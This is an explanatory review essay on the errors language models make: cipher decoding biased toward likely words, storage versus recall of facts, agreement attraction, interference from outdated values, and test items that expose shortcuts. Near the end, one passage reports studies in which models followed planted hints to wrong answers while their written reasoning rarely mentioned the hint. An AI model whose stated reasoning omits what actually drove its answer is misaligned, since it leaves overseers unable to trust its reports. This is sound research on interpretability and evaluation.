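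GPT-4 answered directly in those tests. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had it write out each decoded letter before giving the whole word. They tested all 25 possible shifts on seven-letter strings, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Each way of solving the task would produce a different curve of accuracy against shift size.

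| If the model... | Accuracy should... |
|---|---|
| follows the rule perfectly | be 100% at every shift |
| counts back through the alphabet and sometimes slips | fall steadily from shift 1 to shift 25 |
| counts in whichever direction is shorter and sometimes slips | fall until shift 13, then recover |
| remembers examples from training | be high only at common shifts, above all 13 |
| leans towards likely answers | be higher for common words than for nonsense |

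If a model takes the shorter direction and gets each step right with probability $q$, and its slips are independent, its chance of decoding a seven-letter word with a shift of $n$ is

$$P(\text{right}) = q^{\,7\min(n,\,26-n)}$$

With $q = 0.99$, this is 93% for a shift of 1 or 25, and 40% for a shift of 13.

GPT-4's results combined the last three patterns. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew to 12 and recovered at the largest shifts. Accuracy also jumped at 13, which Prabhakar and colleagues attribute to memory because counting takes the most steps there. At that shift, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the common words but only 26% of the nonsense. Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model showed similar trends.

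The wrong letters are also consistent with a model that counts in both directions, but they don't show that GPT-4 did so. For a shift of 20, the right letter is 20 places back or 6 places forward. GPT-4 often went 6 places back. It may have chosen the shorter count and gone in the wrong direction, or it may have encoded the letter instead of decoding it, which gives the same result.

GPT-4 wrote out its steps, so Prabhakar and colleagues could compare the separate letters with the final word. For instance, if the letters were S, T, A and Z, a model biased towards likely text might still answer "STAY". The table uses their counts for 100 words of each kind.

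| | All letters right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Shift 4, common words | 26 | 53 |
| Shift 4, nonsense | 21 | 8 |
| Shift 13, common words | 16 | 70 |
| Shift 13, nonsense | 16 | 26 |

GPT-4 got all the letters right about as often for nonsense as for common words. Its accuracy differed much more when it put the letters together, which suggests that the pull towards likely text acts mostly at that step. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a string with one wrong letter counts the same as one with seven, and the letters of common words may have been closer to right. Prabhakar and colleagues say that final answers were generally less accurate than the separate letters, but this is true of only one row in this table.

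At shift 13, GPT-4 more often reached the right answer after writing wrong letters. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it had a second, memorised path straight from the coded text to the answer. This resembles the two-route account of reading, in which people can look up a whole word or convert its letters by rule. But the second path can't consist only of remembered words, because GPT-4 recovered 19 of the nonsense strings at shift 13, compared with one at shift 4. It may have memorised fragments, or which letters rot-13 swaps.

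The written letters contributed to the answer. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, its accuracy fell to about what it was without any steps.

### How much remains in reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to write a long hidden chain of reasoning before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on it. The model was nearly as good at the rare versions of tasks as at the common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from second letters correctly 99.9% of the time.

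This was partly because the tests had become too easy. When every word in a list began with "i", the model again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more reasoning tokens for second-letter acronyms than for ordinary ones, though its accuracy was almost the same. Psychologists similarly use response times to find differences in difficulty between questions that people nearly always get right.

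The likelihood of the answer still strongly affected accuracy. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. That gap is at least as large as GPT-4's, although o1-preview was much more accurate than GPT-4 on both kinds of sentence.

In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models three examples of coded text and asked them to work out the rule and decode a new message. Many answers contained a synonym of the right word. A mistake in decoding letters would hardly ever produce a synonym, so the models must have worked out part of the message and filled in the rest from its meaning. When Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 most predictable messages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%, and that of o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, fell from 24% to 6%. The noise may have made the messages harder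 in other ways too, so lost predictability may not explain the whole drop.

More recent evidence comes mainly from altered puzzles, where the familiar text is a known solution. In one well-known puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) made the pair permanently infertile. A model without written reasoning correctly answered that the number of rabbits would stay the same. A reasoning model rejected this answer as too trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. So more reasoning can also lead a model back to the familiar answer.

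*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) also turned famous puzzles into trivial ones. The gap in accuracy between the two versions was 9 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 and 54 for an older model. Every model improved when the researchers reworded the trivial puzzles to look less like the originals, so the familiar wording caused at least some of the errors.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) paired real riddles with questions that sound like riddles but have plain, literal answers. All nine models did worse on the literal questions. Accuracy fell least for Gemini 3.1 Pro and most for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The more strongly a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely to answer the matching literal question correctly. General difficulty can't easily explain why the same memory would help with one and hurt with the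 other.

By 2026 the effect was smaller in some of the best models but had not disappeared. But the riddles test something broader than the ciphers do, because a model may recall a particular answer or just recognise the style of a riddle and look for a trick.

### Does the pull point to a mechanism?

Human slips also tend to produce familiar outputs, and psychologists explain this lexical bias either by feedback during planning or by a monitor that catches nonwords. McCoy and colleagues suggest two similar explanations for o1. Its sensitivity to likely text may arise as it writes, or it may compare several lines of reasoning and choose the one with the most plausible answer. OpenAI disclosed only the length of o1's reasoning, so outsiders could not check which drafts it had rejected, but they could check this in an open model that shows its reasoning.

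McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe the problem a model has to solve, a kind of description that the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level of analysis. They don't claim that the model solves it by calculating the rule's two factors. Any system that is unsure of the input and has learned which outputs are common should make similar errors. For example, a spelling corrector that combines a list of common phrases with a table of typing mistakes might also change "their owl" to "their own", though its internal workings are nothing like GPT-4's.

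A model with no general preference for likely text could make the same errors if it had memorised the coded forms of common words. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) provides evidence that such memorisation plays a part. With a shift of 3, GPT-4o correctly encoded 64% of texts made of real words but only 4% of those made of nonsense words. Encoded text looks like gibberish in both cases, so a preference for readable output can't explain the difference. With shifts of 6 and 9, GPT-4o encoded none of the same real-word texts correctly, as one would expect if it had memorised coded words from the many web pages about Caesar's cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Musawi and Lu used only 25 texts of each kind, but the differences are large.

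Researchers can also try to measure a model's preferences directly. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small open models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. No answer was better supported than any other, but all three models preferred some shifts, and the two Gemma models favoured small ones. If $y_i$ lists a model's log-probabilities for the possible shifts, measured relative to one of them, for string $i$, the estimated prior in the same units is

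$$\hat{u} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i}{m + \sigma^2 \tau}$$

where $m$ is the number of strings, and $\sigma^2$ and $\tau$ are constants that the researchers choose. With many strings, this is just the average of the model's answers. It is a useful summary of which shifts the model prefers, but Cheng and colleagues say plainly that it does not stand for an object stored inside the model.

These studies therefore give good evidence that the statistics of training text shape a model's errors, and they have led to correct predictions about which questions and even which words a model will get wrong. But they used only the models' answers and output probabilities, and changed nothing inside the models. Suppose an open model decodes the letters S, T, A and Z and then answers "STAY". A researcher could strengthen the signal that carries the "Z" to the final answer. If the model reads the letters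 but gives too much weight to the more likely word, this should make it write "STAZ". If it retrieves the whole word directly from the coded text, the change should have much less effect.

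## Failures of recall and mix-ups between items

G.R., the patient with deep dyslexia, still understood prepositions that he could not read aloud, so a reading test alone would have suggested that he had lost them. Similarly, when a language model gets a fact wrong, the error alone does not show whether the model never stored the fact (an encoding failure) or stored it but did not retrieve it for that question (a recall failure).

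### Facts that models store but do not recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two using only the models' answers. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed another band, Love and Money. The ten questions were:

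- **Two tests of encoding.** Both give the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name appears. In one the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the missing name.
- **Four tests of knowledge, without the passage.** Two direct questions ask for the bassist. Two reverse questions name him and ask for the band. Each pair has one wording close to Wikipedia's and one that is more conversational.
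- **Four multiple-choice questions,** which repeat the tests of knowledge with a list of options.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times with written reasoning and eight times without. If a model gives $c$ right answers and $i$ wrong ones to question $q$, its grade is $g(q) = c/(c+i)$. Calderon and colleagues then define, for a fact $f$ with encoding tests $E_f$ and knowledge tests $Q_f$:

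$$\text{encoded:}\ \ \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known:}\ \ \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests, and knows it only if it passes all four knowledge tests. The encoding tests never allow written reasoning, so that a model can't work the answer out. Each fact then has one of five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
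|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Small models more often failed to encode a fact at all. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

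In models trained to reason, written reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but did not know directly, and at most 20% of the facts they did not encode. One possible explanation is that reasoning makes the answers more varied, so one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. But this would not explain why reasoning also made consistently right answers more common in most of these models. In the larger Gemma models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, it made such answers rarer. Reasoning might also let a model infer the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues think this unlikely because each question needs only one fact, but their data don't exclude it.

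### Is the gap real?

Part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from the definitions. Imagine a model that passes every test with the same 90% probability, with or without the passage, and whose results are independent. It would score

$$\text{encoded: } 1 - 0.1^2 = 99\% \qquad\qquad \text{known: } 0.9^4 \approx 66\%$$

These figures are close to GPT-5's, even though this hypothetical model has no special difficulty with recall. Real results on the same fact are surely correlated, which would shrink the effect, but comparing pass rates for each kind of question would be fairer.

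The same problem affects the finding about rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models usually store rare facts but have trouble retrieving them. But a lenient test that nearly every fact passes will hide differences in difficulty that a strict test would show.

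A model might also guess a fact from the passage. To prevent this, Calderon and colleagues had another model remove facts that were easy to guess that way. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the remaining facts, so the passage alone isn't enough for every model to guess the answers. But larger models have learned more about the world and can guess better. The study lacks a control with passages that the models can't have seen, such as ones about events after their training. The success rate on those would measure how often the models guess correctly.

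Cueing is less of a threat, because a cue can only help a model retrieve something it has stored. But the model may have stored a sentence rather than a fact. A model that has memorised the Wikipedia passage word for word could supply "Bobby Paterson" at the right point and still be unable to use his name anywhere else. Calderon and colleagues would count this as a recall failure, but it would be just as reasonable to say that the model never stored the fact in a form that could answer questions. Because they did not look inside the models, their data do not favour either description.

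### Questions asked backwards

Models do worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 83% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions correctly for 74%. Berglund and colleagues documented this weakness in 2024 and named it the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" often fails to produce A when given B. A common reading is that the model learned the link in only one direction.

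The models' disadvantage on reverse questions disappears in multiple choice. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that models have the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

This goes further than the evidence, because a multiple-choice question includes the missing name among its options. A model that can recall "Paterson" from "Love and Money", but not the reverse, would fail if simply asked which band Paterson formed. If the question lists four bands, the model can check which one leads to Paterson, using only the forward link. Written reasoning would also let the model propose bands and check them, and it did cut GPT-5's gap from nine points to two. The options can contain clues as well. For this fact, one of the three wrong options is Friends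 Again, which the question itself mentions.

The multiple-choice result shows that models can use the fact when the question is reversed, but not that the link itself works in both directions. With an open model, a researcher could ask reverse questions that it fails and train a probe to detect the band's name in its internal state. If the probe detected the name before the model had written anything, the model would have got from B to A by some route but failed to output the name.

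### Ignorance and error

Better evidence that models store more than they recall comes from training that can't have taught them the facts being tested. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three open models that answered without written reasoning, rewarding them for each right answer. They then tested the models on facts that did not appear in the training questions. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average, relative to its starting level. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 46%.

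The models seem to have learned more than what kind of answer the test requires. Ordinary training on the correct answers should teach that too, but Llama scored only 29% after it.

Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to each question before the training. Among questions that a model at first got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those where the right answer had turned up 9 to 16 times, and 6% to 13% of those where it had never turned up. An answer's absence from 128 tries does not show that the model lacks it, because an answer with a 1% chance on each try has a 28% chance of never appearing ($0.99^{128} \approx 0.28$). Occasional right answers are also weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that keeps guessing will sometimes name the right country or year. On SimpleQA, a much harder set where the models initially got about 4% to 5% right, the training made no meaningful difference.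 The models may have lacked the facts or given too few right answers to reward.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested whether changing the prompt could make a model get facts wrong that it seemed to know. They asked each question six times. If all six answers were right, they counted the fact as known, and if none were, they attributed wrong answers to ignorance. They left out questions that got a mix of right and wrong answers. With the changed prompts, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters got 4% to 24% of the known facts wrong. Prompts that contained wrong answers to other questions led to the most errors, but the models also made some errors when asked for entirely factual answers. When asked this way, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The request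 may not have caused these errors, since the new prompt also had one worked example where the original had three.

Adding an instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, but no more than about 3% of the errors from ignorance. This gap is partly to be expected, because almost any change of prompt will do better on questions that the model has answered correctly six times than on questions it has never answered correctly. More usefully, Simhi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states that distinguished the two kinds of error better than chance, so the difference is at least partly detectable inside the model.

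Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons. The two results are compatible because two wordings can have the same success rate but fail on different facts, and because Simhi and colleagues changed much more than the wording.

### The wrong noun controls the verb

Models also make mistakes when the answer they need is in the prompt, sometimes by substituting an item from memory. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave models false data to put into sentences. Given 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date. Overall, false data lowered the average score for sticking to the input by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. With a second model as grader, whose scores agreed less well with people's, the drop was 0.18.

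In other errors, the wrong item comes from the text itself. These are the closest thing in language models to the human slips in which two words of a sentence trade places. One of them is well known from human speech, where a speaker can say "are" after "the key to the cabinets". Psychologists call it agreement attraction because the nearer noun seems to attract the verb.

*Distinct Patterns of Syntactic Agreement Errors in Recurrent Networks and Humans* (Linzen and Leonard, 2018) compared people with recurrent networks, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and has no attention heads. Both made attraction errors, in which a verb agrees with a distracting noun instead of its subject. But when the distracting noun was inside a relative clause, as in "the key that opened the cabinets", people made fewer errors and the networks made more. Extra distracting nouns also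 increased the networks' errors but not people's. A comparison of overall accuracy would have missed both differences. People may treat the clause as a separate unit, as they seem to when they plan speech, while the networks were more influenced by the nouns they had already read.

In *Neural Language Models Capture Some, but Not All, Agreement Attraction Effects*, Arehalli and Linzen (2020) tested recurrent networks on six published experiments originally run on people, and the networks reproduced the main result of three.

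In *The Emergence of Number and Syntax Units in LSTM Language Models* (2019), Lakretz and colleagues found that a recurrent network used just two of its units to carry "singular" or "plural" over long distances, and that ablating them damaged long-distance agreement. This implies that the network should struggle when one long dependency sits inside another, because the outer subject already occupies those units. The inner verb then has to rely on short-range memory, which the nearest noun can overwrite. Lakretz and colleagues confirmed this in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2021). The network did worse than chance on such sentences, so it was systematically following the wrong noun. People also found them difficult but stayed above chance, so they must have some way of holding the inner subject that this network lacked.

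### Old values that return

A text can also give several successive values for the same thing, as a medical chart does for blood pressure. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of repeated updates to the values of 46 categories, such as "visual art", and then asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 updates to 100 lowered accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 1,000 would.

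At first, most wrong answers were earlier values of the same category, much as nouns mostly swap with nouns in Garrett's exchanges. The intruding value usually came from just before the latest one when there were few updates, and from further back as updates increased. When accuracy had nearly collapsed, models often gave one of the first few values or a word that had never appeared.

People suffer from this kind of interference too, but Wang and Sun cite experiments in which it levels off after a certain number of old items, while the models kept getting worse. People can also disregard old items when told to. An instruction to forget all earlier values of a category barely helped the models, and their errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to that point. The researchers had more success when they inserted a fake question and answer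 partway through, so that the earlier updates looked like part of a finished task. The human results come from other studies with different materials, so the comparison is loose.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value in the same streams. Every model recalled the first value more accurately. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25% for the first and 3% for the latest. In most similar experiments on people, new material disrupts recall of old material more than the reverse, although the result depends on the task.

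Chattaraj and Raj propose that models use different mechanisms to answer questions about the first value and the latest value. Larger models were much better at recalling the first value but hardly better at recalling the latest, and OpenAI's o1 ranked first on one question and 35th on the other. These results are more persuasive than the difference in accuracy, which could just mean that one question is harder. Still, the first value has an advantage that needs no special memory system, since later updates never change which value was first.

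Another of their results suggests that not all of these errors are mix-ups between individual values. With 200 or more values per category, a model tended to get either more than 85% of the latest values right in a session or fewer than 5%. If old and new values competed separately in each category, most sessions would fall between these extremes. Something that affects the whole session, such as how the model starts its list of answers, probably plays a part. Chattaraj and Raj also found that invented values made up under 1% of errors, which is hard to reconcile with what Wang and Sun saw at high loads.

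### Looking inside at the competition

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, traced the error inside the model. In their version of the task, Qwen2.5 7B made 333 errors, and 331 of them were old values of the right variable. The model was almost perfect on equally long prompts without updates, so prompt length did not cause the errors. The form of the question strongly affected what the errors revealed. On another test, Qwen was about equally accurate whether it wrote freely or chose from a list, but old values made up 82% of its wrong answers when it wrote freely and 29% when it chose from a list.

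When Qwen gave an old value, a probe that chose among 21 candidates based on the model's final internal state still assigned the current value an average probability of 85%. So the model had not lost the current value. This doesn't show that the model was using it, since a value that narrowly missed being the output would be readable from that state anyway.

Guo and colleagues blame attention. A head scores each earlier position and divides its attention according to those scores. In a simplified version, where the chance of copying a value equals the attention it gets, let the current value score $s_c$ and each of $k$ old values score $s_o$. Then

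$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + k\,e^{s_o}}$$

If the current value gets ten times as much attention as each old value, the model copies the current value 83% of the time when there are two old values and only 14% of the time when there are 64. This explains the steady decline only if the model samples its answers. At the same ratio, a model that always picks the most likely value would still be right, so its errors would mean that some old value was getting at least as much attention as the current one.

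To test the explanation, Guo and colleagues took 120 prompts that Qwen failed and made a matching version of each that it passed. The matching prompts had the same values in the same places, but the earlier values belonged to other variables. The researchers then copied parts of the successful run into the failed run and measured how much of the current value's lead over the old one returned. Copying late-layer states restored 78% of the lead, while copying earlier-layer states restored none. Copying only the old values' keys, the part of a state that attention heads match against, restored 49%. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38% of the errors, while removing random heads in the same layers corrected 9%.

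Redirecting attention to the current value also corrected most of these errors in several model families and changed almost none of the correct answers. This result is less informative about the cause, because directing a model to the right answer might help no matter what had gone wrong.

Ambiguity explains some of the errors in more natural conversations. If a user mentions an old preference again, a model may reasonably think that the user has gone back to it. But even when Guo and colleagues labelled the repeated preference as out of date, Qwen answered with it 15% of the time, rising to 37% when it was moved closer to the question. GPT-4o never answered with it in either position.

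Stronger models largely solve the simple task. With 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. On warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though both got all 40 right when given a summary of that state. These failures may have a different cause, because each operation in the logs depends on earlier ones, and a single mistake can lead to a wrong answer even if the model never confuses old values with new.

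### Which name goes with which

A model can also confuse things that belong to different people. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", it has to connect Ann with pie to say who loves pie. Earlier work, including Feng and Steinhardt's, studied these connections in lists of only two or three pairs. The prevailing view was that models use position, so a model would find that pie is in the second pair and answer with the name in that pair.

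Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used longer lists and designed an intervention for which each possible mechanism predicts a different answer. Their example uses two prompts:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Altered:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They run the model on the altered prompt, copy its internal state at the last word, and insert it at the same point in the original. The model will now answer "jam" if it looks for the second pair, "ale" if it looks for whatever goes with Ann, and "pie" if the copied state already points to that word. If the copied state has no effect, the model will still answer "tea".

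All three mechanisms turned up, in nine models from three families. With 20 groups of items, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle, position decided only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from groups close to the indicated position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the score of group $i$ as

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[\,i = i_L\,] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[\,i = i_R\,]$$

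Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups indicated by position, by the word in the question and by the direct pointer, and each square bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The position term is a bell curve, so it also supports neighbouring groups, especially in the middle of the list, where the curve is wider. The other two terms each support a single group. The formula's similarity to the model's probabilities was 0.95, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.44 for exact position alone.

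The direct pointer needed a further check, because copying a state that points to "pie" might just be copying the answer. So the researchers changed the altered prompt to make its answer "cod", a word that was not in the original prompt. Inserting the state from the same layer did not make the model say "cod". This is the expected result if the state was a pointer, because the original prompt had no "cod" for it to point to. Inserting the state from the next layer, after the model had retrieved the word, did make the model say "cod".

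The confusions between neighbours in this study all come from interventions. In an ordinary prompt, the three mechanisms indicate the same group, so imprecise position information may not cause errors. If it does, the errors should occur mostly in the middle of long lists, and the wrong item should usually come from a nearby group. Counting a model's errors on plain lists would test this, even without access to the model's weights.

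## Test items designed to expose shortcuts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to alter a model's internal state to separate three mechanisms that normally give the same answer. Sometimes researchers can separate mechanisms just by choosing the right input. They list the mechanisms a model might be using, find an input on which those mechanisms give different answers (a conflict item), and see which answer the model gives.

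Usually one candidate mechanism is the rule the test's designers had in mind and another is a shortcut, a cue that gives right answers on the usual data without the ability the task was meant to test. Both give the same answers on ordinary items, so no number of right answers on those items can show which one the model uses. A conflict item is one where they give different answers. The puzzle about infertile rabbits was a conflict item because the remembered Fibonacci solution and the altered wording led to different answers.

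### Sentences that share their words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced the best-known conflict items in language research in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. They tested four systems, including BERT, a Google model that was then among the best at the task. All four had learned it from MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs.

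"The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by checking that every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Swapping the nouns in the first sentence separates the two methods, because "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge", even though the words still match.

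McCoy and colleagues had reason to expect the word-overlap shortcut before testing for it, because it gave the right answer for 2,158 of MNLI's training pairs and the wrong one for only 261. In 133 of those exceptions, the first sentence contained a negative, such as "don't", that was missing from the second, so a model could learn a separate rule for negatives and keep the shortcut.

The HANS test set contains 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. A shortcut would fail on half of the pairs. To keep out other difficulties, HANS uses only plausible sentences, and only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in the models' training data.

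All four models were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

A score far below chance is more informative than a poor one. A model guessing on these sentences would score near chance, and a model that applied the intended rule with occasional slips would get most of them right. These models gave the same wrong answer almost every time, so they were not applying the intended rule to those items.

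Errors on HANS do not by themselves show that a model counted shared words. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced", and a model could get this wrong because the words match or because it accepts any unbroken run of words from the first sentence. In every HANS pair, the first sentence contains all the words of the second, so a model that answered "yes" to any pair of short, simple sentences would have scored much the same.

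Some of BERT's results don't fit word overlap. Given sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT correctly rejected "The doctor resigned" 49% of the time but never rejected "The lawyer danced". Both conclusions use only words from the original sentence, so a model that looked only at the words would have accepted both every time. BERT may have learned something about the clause that follows "if". The case for word overlap is clearer for another of the four systems, the Decomposable Attention model, because it receives no information about word order and so can't tell who paid whom.

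BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed. It did well on other tests that required it to find the subject of a verb, and adding HANS-like pairs to the training data made the failures less severe.

### A hundred copies of one model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) then showed in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* how much a HANS score can depend on chance. They trained 100 copies of BERT on the same MNLI examples, all starting from the same general language training. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the small component that chooses the label.

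| Test | Lowest copy | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI items | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS pairs where word overlap misleads | 5% | 55% |
| The subset that swaps subject and object | 0% | 66% |

On the ordinary items, pairs of copies gave the same label 93% of the time on average. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 items, and all 100 were wrong on another 526. Nobody could have predicted from these answers which copies would fail on HANS. Even the best copy scored only modestly above chance on the swapped sentences, so none had learned the grammar well.

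Given this scatter, BERT's original 0% describes only one trained copy, and another copy from the same recipe might have scored 40%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit the training data equally well, and that small chance differences in training determine which one a copy ends up with. The MNLI data encouraged the shortcut, but not every copy relied on it to the same degree.

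Later work found that the copies also differed internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study in which Juneja and colleagues tested whether they could gradually change one copy's weights into another's without making the model worse along the way. They could do this within the group that did well on HANS and within the group that did badly, but not between the two. The groups had therefore learned different solutions, so the low scores were probably not just bad luck on the test. The finding doesn't identify the shortcut, because it concerns the weights as a whole rather than any particular calculation.

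### School problems with new numbers

For later models, researchers often built conflict items by altering a familiar test. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A model should do equally well on the new versions if it solves the problems, but worse if it partly remembers the originals. Most of the models they tested scored lower on average.

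Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that chance alone would produce much of the variation. Each version of the test had only 100 questions. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, the standard deviation of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

For a model that gets 90% right, this is three percentage points, so a drop of three or four points in one model is weak evidence of anything. Drops in many models are stronger evidence, but the results are not independent because the models all answered the same original questions. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, which would lower the score even of a model that had memorised nothing.

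Accuracy dropped much more in another part of *GSM-Symbolic*, which added remarks that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185.

If the remark had merely disrupted the model's arithmetic, the answer could have been wrong by any amount, so subtracting five suggests that the model turned the remark into an operation. It may have matched "but five of them" to problems in which some of the fruit is rotten. Or it may have treated every fact as relevant, as a pupil might, because school problems usually contain only facts that matter. Adding a warning that some details are irrelevant would help to separate these explanations.

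### Hints that models follow but don't mention

Changing the numbers in a problem may also change how hard it is. Turpin and colleagues avoided this in 2023 by leaving the question unchanged and adding a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. The cue was either an answer suggested by the user or a set of worked examples in which the right option was always "A". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the cues lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks.

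The same question appeared with and without the cue, so the difference in answers shows that the cue influenced them. This is stronger than the evidence from HANS, where researchers had to infer the cue from the pattern of failures. But when Turpin and colleagues read 426 of the models' written explanations for the suggested wrong answer, only one mentioned the cue. The others argued for the answer on its merits.

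Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Researchers therefore can't rule out a shortcut just because the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. The omission also doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, because a hint may make an answer more likely without leading the model to write about the hint.

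### Colour words in the wrong ink

Psychologists have used conflict items on people since the 1930s. In the Stroop task, someone sees a word such as BLUE printed in red ink and has to name the colour of the ink. Reading is so well practised that it interferes, and people take longer than when the word and the ink match, though they still make few mistakes.

In *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (2026), Patel, Wang and Fan gave the task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using images that each showed a list of up to 40 words. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that, with mismatched words, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five, 57% in lists of ten, 22% in lists of 20 and 15% in lists of 40. Claude named 76% correctly in lists of 20 but only 24% in lists of 40. Dolan's *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total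 collapse on classic psychology test* (2026) gives lower figures for the longest lists, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude.

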